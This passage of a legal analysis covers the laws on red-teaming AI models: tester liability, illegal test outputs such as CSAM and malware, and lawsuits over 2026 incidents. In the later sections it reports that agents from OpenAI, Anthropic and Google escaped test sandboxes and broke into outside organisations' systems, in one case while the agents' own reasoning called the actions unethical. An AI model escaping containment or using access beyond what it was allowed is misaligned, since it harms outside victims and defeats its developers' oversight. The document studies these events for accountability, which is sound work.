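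No publicly reported prosecution appears to have cited section 4. This is weak evidence that the order has had no effect, because prosecutors must name the law that the defendant broke in an indictment but need not mention the President's priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the task as ongoing, with no deadline. Prosecutors also did not need the order to bring such cases. Months before Trump signed it, the Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested* announced charges over the deletion of government databases, in which AI played a minor part.

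The Associated Press reported on September 24, 2026 that the FBI had not announced any investigation of the AI companies whose models hacked outsiders during tests (*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, ABC News). FBI director Kash Patel suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. His answer is reassuring for well-meaning developers, but it binds the FBI even less than a written policy binds prosecutors.

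### Showing good faith

A prosecutor has to infer a tester's motive from what she did, wrote and kept, and the best evidence dates from before anyone accused her.

A tester's written plan should state what flaw she is looking for, which systems she will touch, who has given permission and when she will stop. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that weaken an AI system's guardrails for a test to record the risks, the containment measures and the people who approved the decision. They think this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. A lone researcher can do the same on one page. But if she writes that she will open patient records without the hospital's consent, a prosecutor can use the plan to prove intent.

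A tester can sometimes avoid unauthorised access altogether by using test accounts. To find out whether a chatbot reveals one customer's orders to another, she can open two accounts and try to retrieve the second account's orders from the first. Where she cannot avoid other people's data, she should look at as little as possible and avoid keeping copies. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists, and expects researchers not to extract or delete data.

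The tester's logs will record whether she stopped once she had proved the flaw existed. One exposed record is enough to prove that a system leaks, so a tester who collected 5,000 will have difficulty explaining why she needed them.

A tester who promptly reports a flaw shows why she wanted the information. The Department of Justice's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers its own websites, tells researchers to ask before testing if they are unsure whether a system is in scope. It requires reports to describe the flaw, its likely effects and how to reproduce it. Someone who sends a company a report like that is helping it fix the problem. She can usually still publish, but should agree on the timing with the company.

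Accepting a bounty that the company advertises is normal, but a tester who demands money to keep quiet can make all the other evidence of a good motive worthless.

### The same prompts from two people

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that can look up customers' orders. A researcher and an extortionist each open an ordinary account and send it the same ten prompts. The tenth makes the chatbot show a stranger's order, including her home address. Both know that customers may see only their own orders.

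The researcher stops there. She blacks out the address in her screenshot, reports the flaw the same day and says she will publish in 90 days. The extortionist emails the shop demanding $50,000 and threatens to publish the order and the prompts if it doesn't pay.

| | Researcher | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mean to see a stranger's order? | Yes | Yes |
| Offence under (a)(2) | Probably a misdemeanour | Probably a felony, because he wanted money |
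| Extortion under (a)(7) | No | Yes, with up to five years in prison |
| 2022 charging policy | Prosecutor should decline | No protection |
| Lawsuit by the shop under the CFAA | Possible if it lost $5,000 | Possible if it lost $5,000 |

Up to the tenth prompt, the two have done the same thing with the same intent. The charging policy's commentary lists opening another user's account on a shared service as conduct the Department may prosecute. The researcher avoids a federal charge only because the prosecutor declines to bring one, and the shop can still sue her despite her good motive. She could have shown the same flaw with much less legal risk by aiming the prompts at a second account of her own.

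The extortionist can expect a prosecutor to take the case seriously. In a conventional hacking case in September 2026, a judge sentenced a former soldier to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution for conspiring to break into telecommunications companies' databases and demand ransoms (Department of Justice, *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme*, 2026).

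If the ten prompts produce only forbidden answers, such as insults, and no customer's data, probably neither person has violated (a)(2). The extortion offence in (a)(7) may not apply either, because it covers threats to damage a computer or to reveal information obtained through unauthorised access. But another federal law, 18 U.S.C. 875(d), makes it a crime to try to extort money by sending a threat across state lines to harm a company's reputation. The extortionist could face up to two years in prison under that law, even if his prompts were legal.

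It would not help him to say that he began as an honest researcher and thought of the money only after the tenth prompt. Even if he entered the system in good faith, he did not use what he found primarily to make it safer. The researcher may ask whether the shop offers a reward, but she could get into similar trouble if her decision to publish depends on the answer.

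## Can the output of a test be illegal in itself?

It is a crime to make or possess a few kinds of material, however the tester obtained them. Written permission for every prompt does not change this, because a company cannot waive a criminal law that exists to protect other people. The researcher who saw a stranger's shop order, by contrast, risked a charge because of how she obtained it.

Most of what a jailbroken model produces is lawful, however unpleasant. The clearest exception is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated sexual images of children.

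### The American offences

A test's output can be illegal in itself mainly under two federal statutes. Section 2252A of the federal criminal code forbids knowingly receiving, distributing or possessing child pornography, which includes altered images of an identifiable child and computer-generated images that look like photographs. Stanford CIS (2025) notes that using a computer to create such images of real children has been a federal crime for almost three decades. Section 1466A forbids producing, receiving, distributing or possessing obscene images of child sexual abuse, including drawings, even if the child does not exist.

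Congress passed the second statute, section 1466A, in response to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without real children. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that section 1466A survives that decision because it covers only obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn therefore concludes that some AI-generated material is protected speech and some, such as faked sexual images of real teenage girls, is not. A tester cannot know beforehand which kind of image a model will produce, so this distinction is of little help to her.

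In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors charged a man under section 1466A for using an image model to generate obscene pictures of fictional minors. Pfefferkorn's *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* reports that in 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin let the production charge go ahead but dismissed the possession charge, and that the government appealed. The dismissal relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material in a person's own home. Even if read broadly, that right would give little protection to an engineer whose test images are on her employer's server.

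Both statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly. A tester who asks for something innocent and gets an illegal image has not knowingly produced it, but if she realises what it is and keeps it, she knowingly possesses it. Both statutes also give people charged with possession a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them, or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defence suits someone who comes across one image by accident, but it doesn't help someone running a systematic test, which needs many attempts and a record of the results. It also doesn't apply to a production charge.

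Neither statute has a research defence, and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy covers only the CFAA.

Federal law also requires online services to report apparent child pornography to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report all AI-generated material of this kind without trying to work out which images were protected. If the chatbot researcher tried this test on a hosted model through her own account, the company might have to report her.

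Stanford CIS observes that laws against AI-generated CSAM target the person who creates or shares an image, not the company that supplied the tool. But a company that tests its own model becomes the person creating the image, so it may face less criminal risk if it releases the model untested than if it tests the model thoroughly.

### Testing without making the images

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes how developers and charities work around the law. One method is to infer a model's abilities from lawful outputs. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can combine the two. A developer can test for each ability separately without making anything illegal, and might hope to solve the problem by removing one of the two kinds of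 content from the training data.

This may not work. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as children, and found that the model could still combine that concept with another. In their test, it drew a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that developers who filter their data still need to test the finished model.

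Another method is to rely on someone legally allowed to handle the material. According to Mithani, NCMEC is the only group in the United States with federal authorisation to do so. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can store and review the images. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, said that Thorn would do more adversarial testing if the law were clearer about which parts were risky.

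Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, advises testers to imitate offenders' real behaviour "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". These two aims conflict here because offenders break the law. Few companies describe their testing. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child exploitation material, but did not explain how.

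### Proposals in Congress

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for this testing, perhaps limited to a company's employees and contractors so that offenders cannot pose as researchers. She has also suggested a public letter from the Justice Department promising not to prosecute, though a later administration could withdraw it. Private agreements between the Department and individual companies are possible but would be hard to extend to a whole industry. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its own possession law, but the federal statutes still apply there.

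Riana Pfefferkorn made the case again in *The New York Times* in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws do not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users. Her Stanford HAI profile records that she called for immediate hearings in Congress.

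Several bills address related problems without settling this question. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would encourage developers to find, remove and report known abuse images in their training data, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). It would offer limited protection from liability for that work, which is different from testing what a model produces.

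Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would stop federal agencies from buying AI that generates this material. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop benchmarks and tests, and let victims sue for $50,000 without proving their losses. PolicyRisk's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill, mentions no protection for the people who would run those tests.

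The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (BillTrack50, 2025), which the Senate has passed, would shield approved cloud companies that store CSAM for the police. Congress could write a similarly narrow immunity for AI testing, with named recipients, a stated purpose and security requirements. Politics may be a larger obstacle than drafting. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see safer testing as a favour to big technology companies that deserve punishment.

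### The British testing defence

British law goes further and makes it an offence, under the Protection of Children Act 1978, to make an indecent photograph of a child or a "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Someone charged with possessing or distributing images can try to prove a legitimate reason, and in *Atkins v DPP* (2000) the High Court accepted that genuine academic research could be one, though it advised courts to be sceptical. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore slightly overstates the law when it calls creating or possessing this material illegal "in all contexts". But the legitimate-reason defence does not cover making an image, which is what a test of an image model may do.

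On November 12, 2025, the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. Two weeks later, Lord Hanson, the minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, acknowledged that testers could be prosecuted for illegal images they created during testing (Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). Section 111 of the resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to create a defence for authorised people who test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to do so.

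Section 111 has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it does not protect anyone by itself. Three things have to happen before a tester can rely on it:

1. The government drafts regulations that set out the defence, and both Houses of Parliament approve them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises the tester.
3. The tester keeps to the conditions attached to the authorisation.

The government does not seem to have completed even the first step. A British developer that made these images to test its model would still be committing an offence.

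The Act does not say who should qualify. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and child protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that government officials could carry out tests. AISI expects "a small number of organisations". The Act does not exclude independent academics, but they would have to persuade a minister that they needed to do the work and could do it securely.

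The conditions are also unsettled. The regulations may let the Secretary of State impose, change, suspend or withdraw conditions and charge fees to cover the cost. They may also make it a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. A group of experts is to help design practical safeguards to prevent illegal images from leaking and to protect the people who have to view them.

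The defence can cover more than images of children, as the Act also lists offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults without their consent. Hanson explained in a letter that the defence would also allow tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming. One system will apply across the United Kingdom. When a committee of the Scottish Parliament asked why Scottish ministers would not have their own powers, the UK government answered that separate rules might diverge and leave testers uncertain about the law (Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)).

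An authorisation would be a defence only to British offences. A London company that ran its tests on servers in Virginia could still be prosecuted under section 1466A.

### When the model itself is illegal

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", a thing made or adapted for creating sexual images of children. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years and was not yet in force in late August 2026.

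The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the offence covering AI models adapted to create sexual images of children will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. A researcher who downloads a model and removes its safety training to study refusals in general has probably not adapted it for creating these images, even if it can now produce them. His legal risk would be much greater if he fine-tuned a model on sexual content involving children to measure how easily an offender could do the same.

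A researcher might instead collect models that offenders have already adapted. People who possess such a model have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, but the researcher could not use this defence because he knows. He would need either a testing authorisation or proof that he acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An academic working with the police might be able to prove this, but it would be harder for one who was only writing a paper.

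Notes from a test could also be illegal to possess. Britain already bans possession of manuals on abusing children, and the Act will extend the ban to guidance on creating abuse images. A detailed record of how a tester got a model to produce such images could count as guidance, although the existing offence has a defence for people with a legitimate reason.

### Other kinds of output

No other output carries the same risk, since other offences usually depend on what the tester intended or whether she passed the material on. The table below shows how the main criminal laws apply. It also covers ordinary copyright infringement, which is rarely a crime.

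| Output | Making or obtaining it | Keeping it | Sharing it | Is research a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children (US) | Offence | Offence | Offence | No |
| Sexual images of children (UK) | Offence | Offence | Offence | For keeping or sharing, with a legitimate reason; for making, only once the new defence exists |
| Malicious code (UK) | Offence if meant for hacking | Not by itself | Offence if meant for hacking, or if the sharer believes that use is likely | No, but an honest tester usually lacks the intent |
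| Malicious code (Germany) | Offence if preparing a crime | Not by itself | Offence if preparing a crime | No, but an honest tester usually lacks the intent |
| Terrorist material (UK) | Offence to record it | Offence | Separate offence, with intent or recklessness | Yes, as a reasonable excuse |
| Weapons information (US) | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Offence in some circumstances | No general defence, but published information is often exempt |
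| Personal data (UK) | Offence without the data controller's consent | Same | Same | Sometimes, if in the public interest |
| Trade secrets (US) | Offence if taken for someone's economic benefit | Same, if known to be stolen | Same | No, but reverse engineering is lawful |
| Copied text (US) | Possible infringement | Generally lawful | Possible infringement | Often, as fair use |

### Malicious code

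American federal law does not generally forbid writing or keeping malicious code, though it does forbid sending it to cause damage. One exception is 18 U.S.C. 2512, which forbids making or possessing technology that a person knows, or has reason to know, is designed mainly for secretly intercepting communications.

Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers hacking tools, someone who makes or obtains a program commits an offence only if he intends it for a hacking crime or obtains it in order to supply it for one. A tester who asks a model for malware to see whether it will comply, and keeps the result on an isolated machine, has no such intention. But she would commit an offence by publishing the malware if she believed that someone was likely to use it for hacking, even if she hoped that nobody would. She can avoid this by sending the code to the model's developer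 and publishing only a description.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code forbids producing, acquiring or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, if the person is preparing such a crime. German security researchers feared that the law would ban their ordinary tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court read it narrowly, holding that a program is not covered just because a criminal could use it, and that a person who tests systems with their owners' consent is not preparing a crime. A model that can write both useful software and malware is therefore not an illegal tool under section 202c. Malware that it writes on request might be, so whether the tester broke the law would depend on their intention.

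### Terrorist and weapons information

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 is much stricter, because it requires no terrorist purpose. It covers anyone who records or possesses information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, or who views it online. The prosecution has to show that the defendant knew she had the document and knew what sort of information it contained. A tester who saves a chatbot's answer containing such information could easily meet this description. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

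But she has a defence if she had a reasonable excuse, and since 2019 the Act has expressly listed academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. Once she produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This is far more generous than the law on images of children, under which the defendant must prove the defence. A company's in-house tester may not be doing "academic research", but the list is not exhaustive, and safety testing for a developer seems a good candidate. Passing the material on is a separate offence under the Terrorism Act 2006 if she intends to encourage or assist terrorism, or is reckless about doing so.

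In the United States, the First Amendment makes a law like section 58 unlikely. 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a crime to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans to use it that way. A researcher who reports a dangerous answer to the developer intends to prevent such use.

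Testers can more easily break export rules by accident, since these rules don't depend on intent to cause harm. Sending controlled technical data to a foreign colleague, even one working in the same American office, can require a licence. A wilful violation is a crime, and an innocent one can still lead to a civil penalty. Much published information is exempt, but a tester may not know whether a model has repeated something from a textbook or produced something new.

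Nuclear weapons information is a special case because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it regardless of who produced it, and the government has long maintained that this includes private work. A person who discloses it commits a crime if they intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe the information will be used to do so. Anthropic has assessed the nuclear risks of its models with the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts are already allowed to handle such information.

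### Personal data, trade secrets and copied text

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain, disclose or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The penalty is a fine. Someone who acts with a view to academic or journalistic publication has a defence if they reasonably believe the public interest justifies doing so.

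The same Act contains a testing defence that predates the one for CSAM by eight years. Identifying people from anonymised data is normally an offence, but not for someone who is checking whether the anonymisation works, intends no harm, reasonably believes that the test is in the public interest and reports the result promptly, within 72 hours if feasible. The tester does not need a minister's permission. Parliament could be more trusting here because the test creates no new abuse images.

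Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime in the United States under 18 U.S.C. 1832 if the thief intends to economically benefit someone other than the owner and knows or intends that the theft will harm the owner. A researcher who makes a chatbot reveal its system prompt in order to report the flaw usually has neither aim. In a civil case, however, the owner needs to show only that the researcher used improper means, such as misrepresentation, and knew or had reason to know it. Reverse engineering does not count as improper means. The OpenEvidence lawsuits left open whether extracting a system prompt is closer to misrepresentation or to reverse engineering.

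Civil copyright infringement requires no guilty mind, so a tester can infringe without realising that a model's answer came from a book. Infringement becomes a crime only if she acts wilfully and meets further conditions, such as seeking financial gain. Copying text to find out what a model has memorised is often likely to be fair use, particularly if she publishes only short passages. If she extracts an entire novel and puts it online, her research purpose will not help her much, because readers no longer need to buy the book.

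## Who is liable when a test harms outsiders?

A company needs nobody else's permission to test its own model on its own computers. In 2026, however, several such tests spread to outsiders' computers. Computer crime law depends heavily on what a person decided, and no person had decided to attack those computers.

### The 2026 incidents

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had weakened their guardrails for this and put them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to Cohen and colleagues, who wrote in early August, the models got out on July 9. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, whose website AI developers use to share models and data, and carried out about 17,000 actions there.

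Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were the source. OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026).

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. An outside account published the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated among themselves. Two of the writers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the hack the most severe activity of its kind by its models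 so far and attributes it mainly to a research model that it used only internally. OpenAI has counted four victims in all.

Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. One model reached a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left the tests connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they were offline. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until then. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

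The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. Uren (2026) adds in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* that Meta has disclosed similar incidents. Later reports described an attempt on a university's digital library and access to an Australian government healthcare database.

Victims often learned of an intrusion only because the company that caused it told them. People cannot sue over an intrusion they don't know about, so in practice liability depends partly on how carefully companies look for their own accidents and whether they admit to them.

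### Did OpenAI intentionally access Hugging Face?

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result recklessly causes damage. A company arguably disregards a known risk if it switches off a model's safeguards, has it exploit software flaws and leaves it any route to the internet. Executive Order 14409 makes AI cases like this a priority.

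The weak point is the requirement that the access be intentional. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but OpenAI did not mean its models to enter Hugging Face's computers. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986. The Senate committee responsible explained that it wanted to leave out people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness, and a badly contained test looks a lot like the latter.

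Section 1030(a)(5)(A) would not help a prosecutor much either, since it requires intended damage.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which software did more than its sender had planned. One is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the government had to prove that Morris intended the access, but not that he intended the damage. His attempt to limit how often his program copied itself did not help him. He had plainly intended the access, since he had designed the program to spread to computers where he had no account.

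In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner alleged that a remote software update from Porsche made his car's electronics malfunction. A federal judge in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The ruling was preliminary, so the judge had to assume that the owner's account was true. In that account, Porsche meant to send the update to his car, and only the malfunction was an accident.

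The two cases show that someone who intentionally accesses a computer can be liable for damage he did not plan, but not that launching a program counts as intentionally accessing every computer it later enters. OpenAI had given its agents practice targets on its own equipment. *Morris* would be a much closer precedent if Morris had built his program for a closed laboratory network and it had escaped through a cable he had forgotten to unplug.

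The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant helps a prosecutor a little. The court attributed the access to the user who had given the agent its task, and OpenAI was both the developer and the user of these agents. The court's reasoning may establish that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, but it does not establish intent.

A prosecutor would therefore need evidence of what the staff knew. If they were practically certain that the agents would enter strangers' computers and ran the test anyway, a court might treat the access as intentional. Courts also accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

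Proving a large company's mental state is harder still, because one team may have seen warning signs while another approved the next test. Courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew, but they have been reluctant to find that a company intended something no single employee intended.

If a prosecutor could prove intentional access, the rest of the case would be easier. Reckless damage is a felony if it causes $5,000 in losses or affects ten or more computers within a year. The package that Anthropic's model published reached 15 systems. If it damaged at least ten of them, it could meet the second threshold without anyone calculating a loss.

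Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue under subsection (g) "under theories of recklessness or foreseeability". This seems too generous, because the plaintiff still has to prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access, and merely causing foreseeable harm is not a violation. Subsection (g) also rules out claims for the negligent design of software, and a company would probably argue that a complaint about a leaky test environment is such a claim.

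### *LASST v. OpenAI*

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in does not rely on the CFAA. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit legal group, sued OpenAI and its affiliated foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. It appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

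#### Section 502

LASST accuses OpenAI of violating section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused them "to be accessed", took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for viruses and similar code.

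Section 502 suits these facts better than the CFAA does, because someone who acts through a machine can easily "cause" access, and the section requires knowledge rather than intent. LASST still has to prove that knowledge. It alleges both that the agents themselves acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

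The argument about the AI agents is more novel. LASST points to METR's finding that some agents described their actions as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning. If a human employee had written that, a court could attribute the employee's knowledge to the employer. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on acting through others, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. A court that follows it would therefore not treat the agents' written reasoning as knowledge it could attribute to anyone else.

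The argument about employees depends on dates. By LASST's account and OpenAI's report, the company had several warnings:

- By May 26, agents in the tests had reached the internet.
- In late May, OpenAI saw models escaping and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On July 5, OpenAI took a compromised piece of internal software offline.
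- On July 7, it resumed the evaluations.
- On July 10 and 11, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This is much worse for OpenAI than the early accounts, in which the models first got out on July 9. It is good evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could escape, but weaker evidence that it knew they were entering other people's computers, particularly as its staff did not notice the July break-in for days. Poor monitoring is usually a sign of carelessness, so to show wilful blindness LASST would need something like a message in which an employee suggests not looking into where the agents had gone.

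#### The missing defence

A California law in force since January 1, 2026 bars one defence OpenAI might have raised. Under Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section still lets defendants raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly to blame. OpenAI could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted the break-in, or that Hugging Face's own security was poor, but it could not simply blame its agents.

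The section also does not relieve LASST of proving its case. If a statute requires knowledge, a defendant who says "we did not know" is denying part of the accusation, which is different from saying that the AI acted alone. In practice the two will be hard to separate, because OpenAI will support its denial by describing what the agents did without telling anyone. A judge will have to decide how much of that explanation the section allows.

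#### Who may sue

A more basic problem for LASST is that the agents did not hack it. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, and LASST is neither. It has therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. A plaintiff can use this law to enforce many other statutes, including criminal ones, but only if the plaintiff has lost money or property because of the practice.

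According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's evidence of a loss is the dozens of hours its staff spent explaining the incident to officials, campaign groups and the public instead of doing other work. The leading case is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, alleged that the insurer Aetna was unlawfully penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent about 200 to 250 hours responding. The California Supreme Court held that staff time can count as a loss if an organisation diverts it to counter a threat to its existing mission, but that time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it does not count.

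LASST probably meets this test if its account is accurate. It has held three briefings, which are different from litigation, and the court in *Aetna* set no minimum number of hours. OpenAI's best answer may be that talking about an AI accident is ordinary work for a group founded to press for safe technology, so the group loses nothing by doing it. The association in *Aetna* could have faced the same objection about advising doctors, but it still won. A federal court might have been stricter, because the US Supreme Court narrowed this kind of standing in 2024, but that decision does not bind California's courts on a California statute.

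The two laws LASST relies on are still in some tension. Section 1714.46 concerns AI that harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST chose to spend time on the consequences.

#### What LASST wants

LASST is seeking an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from engaging in unfair business practices. It is not asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide.

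Judges dislike orders that only tell a defendant to obey the law, because such orders give little idea of what to do differently. The word "knowingly" would also limit the order. If OpenAI did not know about the July break-in, an identical accident might not violate the injunction. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction will make the whole industry change how it develops models. A more specific order, such as one requiring staff to watch certain tests while they run, would be more likely to do that.

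OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court had issued no reported ruling by early December 2026.

LASST's lawyers are also helping with a much more ambitious case. On November 12, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and no defendant had answered by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). LASST's narrower case has a better chance because a court could accept that careless testing breaks the law without stopping all development.

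Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff over the July attack. It owns computers that the agents entered, so it could sue for damages directly under section 502. Its chief executive has said he will not sue and instead wants OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the models did (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). He can still change his mind, because the time limit for suing is two years under the CFAA and three under section 502.

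### Negligence

Hugging Face could also sue for negligence, which does not require knowledge or intent. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm that the law compensates.

#### Duty

California law generally requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others, including strangers. The main exception is for purely financial losses. In 2019, the California Supreme Court decided that businesses near a huge gas leak outside Los Angeles could not recover lost income, because the leak had not damaged their property.

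The same rule would probably stop Hugging Face's customers from suing over business they lost while its services were disrupted. Hugging Face itself has a stronger claim because the agents interfered with its own systems. But courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, and OpenAI could argue that the costs of investigating and replacing passwords are also purely financial losses.

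#### Breach

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand offered a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose it would cost a company $20,000 to have engineers watch a test day and night, and that an escape would cause $1 million in losses.

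| | Chance of an escape | Expected loss (P × L) | Cost of monitoring (B) | Negligent not to monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any known escape | 1% | $10,000 | $20,000 | No |
| After an escape in an earlier test | 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

The precaution and the possible loss are the same in both rows. The earlier escape matters because it gives the company reason to think another one is more likely than it had assumed. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and juries seldom do this arithmetic, but they reason in a similar way when they ask whether a company ignored a warning.

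By this standard, OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation run after seeing escapes in May is hard to defend. OpenAI also acknowledged in its report that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the breach, and a plaintiff can use a company's own statements against it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has given the clearest public view of what reasonable care would have been. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that long-established security practices, such as stronger isolation and monitoring, could have prevented or limited the incident. In November, McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, extended the criticism to other companies. They think some of the world's largest technology firms skipped basic precautions, and that poor monitoring is why the developers discovered most of the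 incidents long afterwards.

Some researchers think this makes the problem sound too easy. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test environment, and better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as models improve. OpenAI could use this to argue that it took reasonable care and was unlucky.

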